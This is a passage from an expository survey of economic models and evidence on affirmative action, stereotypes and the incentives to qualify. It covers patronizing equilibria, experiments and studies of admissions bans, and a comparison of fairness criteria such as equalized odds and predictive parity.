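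The mandate works only if employers still choose by score within B. If they do, a qualified applicant has a better chance than an unqualified one, and some people start to invest in qualifying. But an employer who thinks that everyone in B is unqualified expects the same loss whomever it picks, so it could fill B's places by lottery, and people in B would still gain nothing by qualifying.

### When pay can change

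In these examples, everyone in B gains from the rule because the value of the job is fixed. Fang and Moro consider this fixed value a weakness of the model, since the rule changes how profitable it is to hire from each group, and firms that compete for workers would adjust what they pay.

In *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, Moro and Norman (1999) model firms that set pay according to a worker's group and test score. Each firm needs people in a complex job, where only qualified workers produce anything, and in a simple job that anyone can do. A quota requires each firm to fill both jobs in proportion to the groups' shares of the workforce. People in the complex job earn what the firm expects them to produce. Pay in the simple job settles at what a worker who just meets the standard for the complex job would earn in that job.

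If fewer people in B are qualified, a worker who just meets the standard for B has a low expected output in the complex job. Everyone from B in the simple job then earns less than they produce there, and everyone from A in that job earns more than they produce. This lowers B's income, but people in B now gain more from a high score, so with investment held fixed, the quota usually raises their return to qualifying. By contrast, the patronizing employers in Coate and Loury's model lower that return.

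Moro and Norman found that a quota does not guarantee equality. For any test and any production technology of the kind they considered, the groups can stay unequal under some training costs. But as long as a small share of people would train for no reward, more of group B trains in the most unequal equilibrium with the quota than in the most unequal one without it.

The quota can still leave everyone in B poorer. Suppose a worker produces $100 a day in the simple job, a qualified worker produces $300 in the complex job, and everyone in B starts out in the simple job earning $100. Suppose also that so few people in B train that even those with the best score have only a one-in-four chance of being qualified. If those outputs stay the same, nobody in B can earn more than $75 under the quota. But with different training costs, the same quota makes equality the only possible outcome, and everyone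 in B gains.

Which model fits better depends on how much freedom an institution has over pay. In Moro and Norman's model, firms pay people from A more than people from B for the same simple job, which Coate and Loury's model does not allow. Fang and Moro note that also requiring equal average pay within each job would produce equality in Moro and Norman's model, but they doubt that a government could easily apply this rule in a more complicated economy. They also note that letting wages vary does not by itself overturn Coate and Loury's main results. New effects appear when the two kinds of work depend on each other. A college place has no wage to adjust, so Coate and Loury's fixed value is the more natural assumption for admissions.

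Fang and Moro describe another model, published by Fang and Norman in 2006, in which a preference harms the group it favours. The model was inspired by Malaysia, which began reserving well-paid public jobs for Malays in 1970. In the model, public employers ignore skill, so a group with better access to public jobs has less reason to acquire skills. Private employers then expect less of the whole group and pay its members less. Under certain conditions, everyone in the favoured group ends up worse off than people with the same training costs in the group that is shut out of public jobs. One condition is that the test of skill is right less than three-quarters of the time. In Coate and Loury's example, by contrast, an accurate test makes the rule more likely to worsen the stereotype. Fang and Moro report that Malays made little progress relative to Chinese Malaysians after 1970, but this comparison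 cannot isolate the effect of the policy.

### When the standard affects something other than training

*Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality* (Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull, 2023) models employers who choose how carefully to examine each candidate. In this model, a quota can destabilize the equilibrium with the least screening and investment, so that employers screen more closely and candidates acquire more skill. Coate and Loury's employers cannot respond this way because their test is fixed.

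In *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, Gu and Norman (2020) keep skills fixed and let workers choose which jobs to take. Equal shares of men and women are qualified, and a qualified person can accept a low-paid job now or stay unemployed and wait for a better offer. If qualified women take the low-paid jobs, a smaller share of the women still looking for work are qualified. Employers with good jobs then set a higher standard for women, which makes waiting less worthwhile, so qualified women keep taking the low-paid jobs.

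In this model, a quota that equalizes men's and women's shares of the good jobs removes every unequal equilibrium. If the women looking for work were less qualified on average than the men, employers could meet the quota only by lowering the standard for women. Qualified women would then have a better chance of a good job than qualified men, and more reason to wait for one, so the pool of women could not stay less qualified. Gu and Norman compared only steady states, not how the labour market would move between them.

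The two models disagree because they concern different choices. Someone deciding whether to train compares a qualified applicant's chances of selection with an unqualified applicant's, so leniency towards unqualified people weakens the incentive to train. A qualified person deciding whether to wait for a good job considers only the qualified applicant's chances. In the original case, the equal-selection rule raises those chances in B from 70% to 100%, so it would encourage qualified people in B to hold out for good jobs even while it discouraged others from qualifying.

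## Do people invest less when the standard is lowered for them?

In a patronizing equilibrium, a lower standard keeps group B less qualified. The argument holds only if people know roughly how much qualifying would improve their chances and adjust their effort accordingly. B's standard must also already be so lenient that lowering it further discourages more people than it encourages.

### Why a lower standard can work either way

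The previous section used a test with scores from 0 to 1. If acceptance is worth 1 and people's costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of people who invest equals the amount by which qualifying raises a person's chance of acceptance.

| Standard | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 19% | 51% | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 1% | 9% | 25% | 49% | 81% |
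| Share who invest | 18% | 42% | 50% | 42% | 18% |

If we plot the bottom row against the standard, we get the hump in Coate and Loury's graph. Lowering the standard from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 32 percentage points to a qualified person's chances and only 8 to an unqualified person's, so investment rises from 18% to 42%. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 8 points for a qualified person and 32 for an unqualified person, so investment falls back to 18%.

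Applicants in Coate and Loury's model differ only in how burdensome it is for them to qualify. If they also differ in ability, lowering the standard can encourage some and discourage others. Suppose a group's exam scores would average 50 without studying, with a standard deviation of 10, and studying adds 10 points. If the pass mark is 70, only people who would otherwise score between 60 and 70, about 14% of the group, have a reason to study. If the college lowers the mark to 60, those people can pass without studying, so they stop. But people who would otherwise score between 50 and 60, about 34% of the group, can now pass by studying, so they have a reason to start. Lowering the mark from 50 to 40 instead cuts the share with a reason to study from 34% to 14%.

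Fryer and Loury (2005), in *Affirmative Action and Its Mythology*, conclude that theory gives little guidance on whether lower standards reduce investment, and that confident claims in either direction are unfounded. Their analysis favours modest targets over very ambitious ones, as does the earlier example of a smaller target for B.

### Laboratory tests of Coate and Loury

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, had people play workers from group B while a computer played the employers. Participants mostly behaved as Coate and Loury predicted when the equal-selection rule should have ended the stereotype, but not when it should have produced a patronizing equilibrium. An earlier version, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, reports that participants invested too much and attributes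 this to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. Patronizing employers accept every qualified worker from B, so investing guarantees the better job.

Kidd and colleagues did not test a case in which the rule should push investment below its starting level. Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, added such a case and also repealed the rule. Their participants were 90 students at an Australian university, all playing workers from B. In each round, a participant learned a randomly drawn cost of qualifying, between 0 and 100 points, and decided only whether to pay it. The computer then drew test results and assigned the participant to a job worth 150 points or one worth 50. Participants played ten rounds without the rule, fifteen under it and ten after its repeal. The instructions described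 an investment game and did not mention discrimination or affirmative action, so participants experienced a change of policy only as a change in their chances of getting the better job.

Each participant played in one of three settings, which differed in employers' initial beliefs. In the equalizing setting, employers believed that 40% of A and 10% of B were qualified, and the rule should have raised B's rate to 40%. In the partly helpful setting (80% and 10%), it should have raised B's rate only to 20%. In the harmful setting (80% and 40%), it should have cut B's rate to 20%.

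| Share of participants investing | Before the rule | Under the rule | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizing: predicted | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Equalizing: all rounds | 45.0% | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Equalizing: last three rounds | 43.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Partly helpful: predicted | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Partly helpful: all rounds | 41.0% | 35.6% | 31.0% |
| Partly helpful: last three rounds | 31.1% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
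| Harmful: predicted | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Harmful: all rounds | 59.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Harmful: last three rounds | 63.3% | 37.8% | 50.0% |

Participants invested more than predicted throughout. Some of the extra investment under the rule made sense, because the computer based employers' beliefs on how many participants had just invested. When 46% of them invest in the harmful setting, employers need fewer failing applicants to fill B's share of the jobs. Investing is then worthwhile for about 30% of participants instead of 20%, but that is still well below the 46% who invested.

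In the harmful setting, investment fell by 13 points when the rule came in, or by 25 points comparing the last three rounds of each phase. This is the drop the pessimistic argument requires, although it started from a higher level. But Feltovich and colleagues report that the rule had no effect there. They compared investment under the rule with an estimate of what it would have been had the earlier phase continued, allowing for the randomly drawn costs and a downward trend over the session. The estimate extends a trend from ten rounds across another fifteen. From the fifth round on, their margin of error includes both no effect and the predicted fall of 20 points, so the result is weak evidence against the prediction.

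By the same method, investment was higher after repeal than under the rule in all three settings. The increase lasted in the harmful setting, faded in the partly helpful one, and was too small to distinguish from chance in the equalizing one. Investment was also higher after repeal when only the last three rounds of each phase are compared, but the average over all rounds rose only in the harmful setting, the only one where Coate and Loury's model implies a rise. Feltovich and colleagues suspect that participants were partly reacting to the change itself, since investment rose after five of the six policy changes and then tended to fall back.

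A computer plays the employer in these experiments, so they test only whether people respond to their chances. They don't measure how someone might feel on learning that an employer holds their group to a lower standard.

### Effort while a preference is in force

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, ran a randomized field experiment that paid students according to how they ranked on a mathematics exam and tracked how much they studied on a mathematics website. A preference for disadvantaged students led most of them to study more and score higher, but the most able of them scored lower. The pass-mark example would suggest this result, since the most able students could now win with less work and many others had a realistic chance of a prize for the first time. The contest covered only one exam, though, so the effects could be larger or smaller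 over years of schooling.

Changes in the law provide evidence on longer-term decisions. In the 1990s a court ruling ended race-conscious college admissions in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court allowed them again. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) studies what happened in high schools after the 2003 decision. In Texas, the gaps between white and minority students narrowed in grades, attendance and college applications. Most of the improvement came from minority students in the top half of the test-score distribution, for whom the policy had most increased the reward for doing well. Lower-scoring students presumably had little chance of getting into a selective university with or without the policy.

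Scores on the SAT, a national college entrance test, improved among both white and minority students in the three states. A preference for one group can raise the standard for everyone else. If white students near the margin had been fairly sure of admission before, a higher standard would have given them a reason to work harder. That could explain their gains, but Texas grades and national test scores alone are not enough to establish it.

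In 1993 India's federal government reserved 27% of its jobs for the Other Backward Classes, an official category of castes that are worse off than the upper castes but better off than the most disadvantaged groups. Khanna (2020), in *Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?*, compared eligible castes with ineligible ones, and people young enough to stay in school longer with people who were already too old. The reservation added about 0.8 years of schooling among eligible students. It had no such effect on poor students from the upper castes, or on better-off members of eligible castes, whom the law excluded, so a general rise in schooling among poor people or among these castes is an unlikely explanation.

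Khanna also used a cut-off in the state of Haryana, where castes were eligible if they scored more than half of the maximum on an index of disadvantage. Students from castes just above the line received about 1.2 more years of schooling than those from castes just below it. In a comparison between states, schooling rose by less and less as the reserved share of places grew, and Khanna suggests that extremely large quotas could reduce schooling.

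These gains do not show that accepting unqualified people is harmless. India's Supreme Court required reserved applicants to meet the same minimum educational qualifications as everyone else, and 58% of federal jobs required a middle-school or secondary-school certificate. In those jobs, the quota improved the chances only of people who had the certificate. In Coate and Loury's terms, it raised the true positive rate and left the false positive rate at zero, whereas a patronizing employer's lower standard, at the margin, raises the false positive rate more than the true positive rate.

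In *Affirmative action, education and gender*, Cassan (2019) found that preferences for the Scheduled Castes, historically the lowest in the caste hierarchy, also increased education, mainly literacy and secondary schooling. Khanna notes that these preferences combined several policies and that only men gained.

### Effort after a ban

A ban on racial preferences should make minority students work harder if preferences discourage them, and less hard if preferences encourage them. California banned racial preferences at its public universities in 1996, and the class that entered in 1998 was the first to apply under the ban. At Berkeley, one of the most selective campuses, the admission rate for underrepresented minorities fell from 52% in the three years before the ban to 25% in the three years after, while the rate for other applicants fell from 32% to 28%.

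Antonovics and Backes (2014), in *The effect of banning affirmative action on human capital accumulation*, examined whether students' work in high school changed after California banned affirmative action. They compared changes in the SAT scores and high school grades of college-bound Californians, and in the gap between white and minority students, with changes in other states over the same period. They found little evidence that achievement had fallen or that the gap had widened. This fits other research they cite, which found that the ban had a limited effect on where students applied and enrolled.

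The finding of little change may mean that students in California ignored the incentive, or that the incentive changed less than Berkeley's admission rates suggest. After the ban, the more selective campuses gave less weight to SAT scores and more to grades and family background in order to admit more minority students, and the university expanded its outreach to them. Only about one in six of the state's high school graduates applied to any of the university's campuses, so the average could hide a strong response among a few students. SAT scores also vary a good deal from year to year within a state, so Antonovics and Backes checked whether California's change was unusual compared with changes in states without a ban. This test is cautious and could miss a modest effect.

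Akhtari and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies on achievement before college, by Furstenberg and by Caldwell in 2010. Both found that bans on racial preferences widened the racial gap in test scores, which agrees with the later findings from Texas. Card and Krueger found that highly qualified Black and Hispanic students were just as likely to send their scores to selective public universities after preferences ended in California and Texas. Fryer and Loury thought this unsurprising, because such students would get in with or without a preference. They suggested looking at grades and attendance instead, which Akhtari and colleagues later did.

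In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that explicit racial preferences in college admissions were unconstitutional. Nine states already had some form of ban, so researchers can compare students there with students in states where the ruling changed the law. It is too early to measure the ruling's full effect on students' effort, because the first students to spend all four years of high school under it will graduate in 2027.

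### When applicants cannot see the standard

These studies concern admissions offices, government jobs, a contest and a laboratory game. None measured how applicants respond to a deployed predictor, so they offer only indirect evidence about such systems. A closer parallel is a Texas law that guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any public university in the state. As with a fixed score threshold, students knew exactly what would get them in. Antonovics and Backes cite two studies that found some students moved to weaker high schools after the law took effect. Students who do this improve their rank without learning more, so a strong response to a scoring rule does not necessarily mean that applicants have become more qualified.

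Applicants may also not know that a standard has changed. The Los Angeles Times printed more than 900 articles mentioning California's ban in five years, and India's reservations set off large protests. But an employer might change the threshold for group B in its software without telling anyone. People in B would then have to infer the change from who gets hired, so they would respond more slowly, whether the new standard encouraged or discouraged them.

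### When one group expects less from success

A fairness constraint changes people's chances of acceptance, but the return to qualifying also depends on what acceptance is worth to them. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when groups perceive that value differently. In its model, people choose how much effort to make, effort and ability together produce merit, and the institution selects the applicants with the most merit, regardless of group. Members of the disadvantaged group expect to gain less from being selected, perhaps because they have seen others in their group earn less in the same jobs.

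In a simple case, two groups of equal size and equal ability apply to an institution that has places for 30% of applicants. The value of a place to an applicant is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. With very many applicants, the effort needed to get in settles at about 0.62, and people make that effort only if a place is worth more than that to them. The institution therefore selects 38% of A and 22% of B. With places for 60% of applicants, it would select 64% of A and 56% of B, and with places for 10%, it would select 20% of A and nobody from B. A selection rule that treats everyone alike can therefore produce a large gap in effort between groups, and in this example the gap is largest when places are scarcest.

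Celis and colleagues suggest that institutions could reduce the gap by offering more places or by raising the value that the disadvantaged group expects. They also worry that software will shape these expectations, and cite research in which language models gave different job and salary advice to people from different groups with the same qualifications. Their paper is theoretical, so it shows how such advice could reduce effort but not whether it has.

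The model covers a single round of selection, but a mistaken expectation could have lasting effects if employers also learn from the outcomes. In the original three-result example, acceptance is worth 0.7, and employers accept a group's unclear results only if more than half of the group is qualified. Suppose both groups start out 56% qualified, and people in B then come to believe the job is worth only 0.6 to them. B's qualification rate drops to 48%, so employers begin to reject its unclear results, and the rate drops again to 42%. If people in B later discover that the job is worth 0.7, the rate recovers only to 49%, which is still below half, so employers go on rejecting B's unclear results.

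## Which fairness criteria give both groups equal reason to qualify?

A fairness constraint changes people's chances of getting a job but can do little to change how much they value it. The return to qualifying is the value of acceptance multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Rejecting one more in every hundred qualified people lowers this return as much as accepting one more in every hundred unqualified people. If acceptance is worth the same to everyone, a criterion gives two groups equal reason to qualify only if the difference between the two rates is the same for both groups.

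### Testing the criteria on a patronizing equilibrium

In the original three-result example, 56% of group A and 44% of group B qualified under the equal-selection rule, even though qualifying was equally hard for both groups. A useful fairness criterion should detect a problem here.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 37.1% |
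| Accepted people who are qualified | 86% | 68% |
| Return to qualifying | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.629 = 0.44 |

Demographic parity holds because employers accept the same share of each group, but they can reach that share in B by accepting unqualified people, which lowers B's return to qualifying. Equal opportunity also holds because employers accept every qualified applicant in both groups, and it doesn't limit how many unqualified people they accept. Equalized odds fails because the false positive rates differ, and that difference is the only reason B's return is lower.

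Equalized odds requires slightly more than equal incentives to qualify. An employer that accepts 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in one group, and 100% and 20% in the other, violates equalized odds, even though qualifying raises a person's chance of acceptance by 80 percentage points in both groups. Equalized odds is also hard to check, since employers rarely learn how many of the people they rejected were qualified.

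Predictive parity also fails in the table, where 86% of hires from A are qualified, compared with 68% of hires from B. Before the rule, the gap ran in the other direction because everyone employers hired from B was qualified. Predictive parity can hold somewhere between those two cases, and the stereotype can still persist.

### A stereotype that passes predictive parity

A different test gives strong, middling or weak results. Among qualified people, 45% get a strong result, 35% a middling one and 20% a weak one. Among unqualified people, 5% get a strong result, 15% a middling one and 80% a weak one. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Employers gain 1 from a qualified hire and lose 2 on an unqualified one, so they accept only applicants with at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified. They accept people from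 A with strong or middling results, but people from B only with strong results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Return to qualifying | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Qualification rate | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 21% |
| Accepted people who are qualified | 86% | 86% |
| Rejected people who are qualified | 27% | 28% |

The employers' beliefs are self-confirming. Of the people with middling results, 78% are qualified in A and 61% in B, so employers are right to accept those in A and reject those in B. Predictive parity holds exactly, because B's hires come from a less qualified group but have met a higher standard, and the two effects cancel out. The stricter version, which also covers rejected people, very nearly holds.

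Patty and Penn describe the difference between the criteria in terms of envy. They call a rule envy-free if nobody who is about to face it would rather belong to the other group, and prejudice-free if nobody would rather do so once the decision is known. When people in both groups want the same things, an envy-free rule must have equal error rates, while a rule with predictive parity is prejudice-free. In this example, a member of B who is deciding whether to train would much rather be in A. A member of B who already has the job gains nothing from a change of group, since an outsider who knows only that they were hired would think equally well of them either way. Training decisions come before the hiring decision, so envy is the relevant test. (In the patronizing equilibrium it is unqualified people in A who would rather be in B.)

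*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) proves that a model can satisfy predictive parity with selection rates almost 100 percentage points apart, whatever the groups' qualification rates. Calibration, the related requirement that predicted chances of success be accurate in every group, is no better for detecting disparities. Patty and Penn note that employers who do not commit to a rule in advance satisfy a version of calibration in equilibrium, and several equilibria may be possible.

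### What equal error rates secure

If qualifying is equally hard for both groups and they value acceptance equally, equalized odds leads the same share of each to qualify. In the original example, the test is equally informative about both groups, so employers must treat the same result alike in both to comply. With 56% of A and 49% of B qualified and A making up 95% of applicants, about 55.7% of all applicants are qualified. This is above the 50% cut-off, so employers accept applicants with unclear results from both groups. The next year, 56% of B qualifies, and demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity also hold. In the same population, the equal-selection rule had reduced the qualified share of B to 44%.

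The level at which the groups become equal depends on A's share of applicants. If A made up less than a seventh, fewer than half of all applicants would be qualified, and employers would reject unclear results from everyone. The qualified share of A would then fall to 49%, and B's would not change.

Penn and Patty (2025) show in *Classification in Equilibrium* that an institution that cares only about accuracy, and anticipates how people will respond to its rule, can gain by discouraging them from qualifying, because a group in which hardly anyone qualifies is easy to classify. In one of their examples, 16% of people would qualify without any reward. The most accurate rule that accepts high scores gets 85% of decisions right and leads 91% of people to qualify. A rule that accepts only very low scores gets 87% right, but only 7% of people qualify. This second rule would satisfy equalized odds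 if it were used on both groups and their scores were equally informative.

Penn and Patty also prove that an institution's decisions cannot penalize people outright for qualifying if two conditions hold. The institution must prefer that a person be qualified, whether it accepts or rejects them, and it must not prefer mistakes about both qualified and unqualified people. An institution that aims to accept only people with at least a given chance of success meets these conditions, as do Coate and Loury's employers, who gain or lose only on the people they accept. Requiring a minimum success rate among accepted people therefore rules out an outright penalty, although requiring equal success rates across groups does not rule out a stereotype.

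Equal error rates also don't remove a gap that comes from unequal costs. Suppose that B's costs in the original example are spread from 0 to 1.25 instead of 0 to 1. If unclear results are accepted from everyone, both groups have a return of 0.56, but only 44.8% of B qualifies, compared with 56% of A. No other standard would help, because accepting unclear results already gives the highest return this test allows.

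### The case for equal error rates when costs differ

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, argue that a government might choose equal error rates in this situation even if it didn't care about fairness. In their model, a court convicts people on noisy evidence, and the government wants as little crime as possible. People commit a crime if their gain from it, relative to the penalty, exceeds the increase in their chance of conviction. This increase is again the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, because they leave honest people with less to lose by committing a crime. The groups differ in their opportunities for lawful work, their penalties and their gains from crime, but the evidence is equally informative about both.

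To minimize crime, the court has to maximize, in each group, the difference between the rates at which it convicts guilty and innocent people. It does this by convicting whenever the evidence is more common among guilty people than among innocent ones. That rule doesn't depend on how tempted a group's members are, so it is the same for every group, and both error rates are equal across groups.

The result goes against a well-known objection to equalising error rates. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that forcing equal error rates on groups with different distributions of risk can make every group worse off. If behaviour is fixed, the most accurate policy applies one cut-off to everyone's predicted risk, and the prediction should use any informative fact, including the group's average. Jung and colleagues reply that the group's average is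 informative but outside any individual's control. A court that uses it changes people's incentives without telling them how to do better.

An employer faces the same choice. Suppose it uses the previous section's test, with scores from 0 to 1, and gains as much from a good hire as it loses on a bad one. Acceptance is again worth 1, and qualifying costs up to 1 in A and up to 1.25 in B. If the employer sets a standard of 0.5 for everyone, which gives the highest return to qualifying, 50% of A and 40% of B qualify. But someone who scores exactly 0.5 then has a 50% chance of success in A and a 40% chance in B, so an auditor who compared the weakest hires from each group would conclude that the employer was favouring B. If the employer instead requires a 50% predicted chance of success from everyone, B's standard rises, its return to qualifying falls, and its qualification rate settles at 37.5%.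 The gap between the groups therefore widens from 10 percentage points to 12.5 under the cut-off that looks neutral.

Whether this argument applies depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Students in Texas and India responded to changes in their chances of selection, but the evidence from California's ban was much weaker. In the model, a wrongful conviction is harmful only because it weakens deterrence, a view few courts would accept. Jung and colleagues list two further conditions, neither of which they think is likely to hold exactly. The court must observe evidence at the same rate in both groups, and the evidence must depend on what a person did and not on their group. The second condition matters more. The first can be relaxed if police choose whom to search so as to maximize successful searches, because the best rule then still equalizes error rates among the people searched.

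### When the score is less accurate for one group

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that qualifying raises a person's average score by 2 points in A but only by 1 in B. The best standard for each group then gives a difference between the true and false positive rates of 0.68 in A and 0.38 in B. An institution that cannot improve the score for B has to lower A's difference to 0.38 to give both groups equal reason to qualify. Equalizing only the false positive rates, at 25%, lowers A's difference much less, to 0.66, and leaves B's at 0.38. Jung and colleagues prove the general version for crime. When the groups' evidence differs only in its average and noise, equalizing either the false positive rates or the true positive rates leads to less crime than equalizing incentives, and separate rules for each group lead to less crime still.

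Komiyama and Shimao compared the criteria in a model of hiring that allows for this problem. A single firm considers many applicants, and within each group a higher score always means the applicant is more likely to be qualified. Acceptance is worth the same to everyone, and the costs of qualifying are spread evenly over the same range in both groups.

They found that applying one standard to everyone may not equalize incentives, although Coate and Loury had expected it to. In one example, unqualified and qualified people have average scores of 0 and 1 in a large majority group, but 10 and 11 in a tiny minority that the firm cannot distinguish from the majority by score. The firm sets a standard to suit the majority, probably not far from 0.5, and so accepts almost everyone in the minority, who then have no reason to qualify. Demographic parity can leave a gap in qualification rates through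 patronizing, and equal opportunity can leave one because it ignores false positives. Only equalized odds ensures that both groups qualify at the same rate in every equilibrium.

The firm equalizes error rates by the method of Hardt and colleagues, which randomizes some decisions about the group the firm can judge better. Suppose that in the original example the best the firm can do for B is to accept 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people. It can match those rates in A by accepting people with unclear results and randomly rejecting two in seven of those who pass, all of whom are qualified. The return in A then drops from 0.56 to 0.42, and A's qualification rate drops from 56% to 42%. B's qualification rate stays at 42%, the same as without the constraint.

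A 2018 simulation by Komiyama and Shimao suggests how large the loss might be. They used an American survey of 2,028 white and 782 Black young people and imagined a firm that wants people with a grade average of at least 3.0 but can't see their grades. A model trained on school records, attitudes and location predicted grades more accurately for white people. They based the firm's payoffs on income differences in the survey. The table shows the best equilibrium under each policy, with gains in dollars per applicant.

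| | Gap in qualifications | Firm's gain | Total gain, firm and applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.8 points | 1,614 | 2,339 |
| One standard for all | 8.8 points | 1,597 | 2,305 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 points | 1,565 | 2,411 |
| Equalized odds | 0 points | 1,004 | 1,412 |

Equalized odds removed the gap but reduced the total gain by about 40%. Demographic parity produced the largest total gain, although it widened the gap. Komiyama and Shimao explain that demographic parity raised the standard for white applicants, which can encourage them to invest when the standard is already lenient. Only the score comes from real people; the model generates the response to each policy, and nobody in the survey had faced any of the policies.

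*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) derives bounds on how much accuracy or welfare an institution loses when it must induce similar effort, within a chosen tolerance, in groups that differ. If the groups differ so much that no useful rule meets a strict tolerance, the institution can limit the loss by loosening the tolerance until the trade-off is acceptable.

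### Changing what acceptance is worth

All these constraints affect the difference between the error rates but not the value of acceptance. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let the institution change that value, which they call the stakes of the decision. They use this to revisit the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity. Chouldechova's formula makes the two incompatible only while the groups' qualification rates differ, and changing the stakes can change those rates. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, had already noticed that equalizing qualification rates would remove the conflict, but they relied on a policy that gradually makes the groups themselves more alike. Penn and Patty instead assume that costs and the accuracy of the score remain permanently unequal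 between the groups.

In the first stage of the method, the institution adds enough randomness to its decisions to equalize both error rates, which it can do without knowing how many people will qualify. It then makes acceptance worth more to the group with higher costs, until the same share of each group qualifies. Equal error rates and equal qualification rates together imply predictive parity. In the example where B's costs run up to 1.25, acceptance would have to be worth 0.875 to members of B and 0.7 to members of A, so B's members would get 25% more for the same decision. The return in B would then be 0.7, 56% of each group would qualify, and 86% of the people accepted from each would succeed.

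Penn and Patty prove that some such combination always exists, however different the groups' scores and costs. The proof is not a recommendation, because the combination they construct accepts half of all unqualified people. They also show when unequal stakes are unavoidable. If, at every level of cost, fewer people in B than in A could qualify at that cost or less, no common value of acceptance can equalize the groups under equal error rates.

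Where the groups' costs do not line up so neatly, equal stakes may be enough. In one example, A's costs average 0 and B's average 1, but A's are twice as spread out (a negative cost means that a person would comply with no reward). With a small reward, a smaller share of B complies. With a large enough reward, 84% of both groups comply, because few members of B have extremely high costs. In another example, B's costs average −1, so a larger share of B would comply with no reward. The only common stakes that make the groups equal are then negative, and compliance falls to 16% in both. Penn and Patty therefore add a requirement that a rule never reduce compliance below its level without a reward. Equal stakes can meet all their requirements only if there is some cost, zero or higher, below which the same share of each group falls.

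The obvious objection to unequal stakes is that the same decision should have the same consequences for everyone. An employer that equalized every statistic in its records by paying members of B more for the same work would still be treating people unequally. Penn and Patty accept that the disparity has moved into the consequences, but they answer that institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision, as with means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. They also cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court held that a formally neutral rule needs justification if it affects groups unequally. They also read the case to mean that unequal treatment may sometimes be warranted as a remedy. They do not claim that unequal stakes are the right remedy in any particular case.

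The comparison with benefits and fines is limited. Those schemes depend on a person's income, so a poor member of A gets the same treatment as a poor member of B, whereas the proof requires stakes that depend on the group. The law also allows less than *Griggs* alone suggests. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) describes a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. The city had feared a discrimination claim if it used the results and promoted no Black firefighters. Coate and Loury favoured bonuses for workers from B who win good jobs. These are also unequal stakes, but the employer would still pay everyone the same.

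## Is it better to judge groups by one rule or by separate rules?

An employer that pays everyone the same for the same job can still judge groups A and B by one rule or by two. One rule has looked safer so far because it closed the gap when qualifying was equally hard for both groups and the test was equally informative about both. But Liu and colleagues observe that institutions often apply one model to everyone and still get very unequal results. They say this happens because equally qualified people from different groups have different records. For example, recommendation letters describe competent men and women differently, and affluent students can afford more extracurricular activities.

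Their 2019 preprint extends Coate and Loury's model to cover this case. The employer sees many features of each applicant instead of a single score, and its rule determines which combinations it accepts. Each year, after people decide whether to invest, the employer retrains and chooses the most profitable rule given how many people in each group are now qualified. The model assumes that the employer knows every rule's true and false positive rates exactly, so it leaves out the problem of selective labels.

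### When one test works for everyone

Suppose a rule judges every applicant correctly, whatever their group. As long as anyone is qualified, this rule earns the employer the most, so the employer's beliefs about the groups no longer affect whom it accepts. Everyone whose cost of qualifying is below the value of acceptance then qualifies. If acceptance is worth 0.8 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 80% of each group qualifies. In the only other equilibrium, nobody qualifies.

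Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for a nearly perfect test, for a single group and an employer that gains as much from a qualified hire as it loses on an unqualified one. Suppose that some rule wrongly rejects at most a share *e* of qualified people and wrongly accepts at most a share *e* of unqualified people. Suppose also that the group's qualification rate starts between *s* and 1 − *s*. Under mild conditions on the costs, the group ends up with at least as many qualified people as there would be if the return to qualifying were

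value of acceptance × (1 − *e*/*s*).

If the error rate is 1% and between 10% and 90% of the group qualifies at the start, at least 72% eventually qualifies. With a 5% error rate, the guaranteed minimum drops to 40%.

A group's starting qualification rate matters because even a small error rate is a serious problem when hardly anyone is qualified. If 1 applicant in 100 is qualified, a test with 1% errors accepts as many unqualified people as qualified ones, and the employer breaks even. If fewer are qualified, the employer would do better to hire nobody than use this test. A group with a very low qualification rate therefore needs a more accurate test than other groups.

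An employer can check whether a nearly perfect rule exists only if it has outcomes for the kinds of people it would normally reject. Liu and colleagues mention that it could get these outcomes by accepting a small random sample of applicants. A low overall error rate doesn't show that one rule works for every group, because the rule can be wrong about most members of a very small group and still be accurate overall.

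### When the best test differs by group

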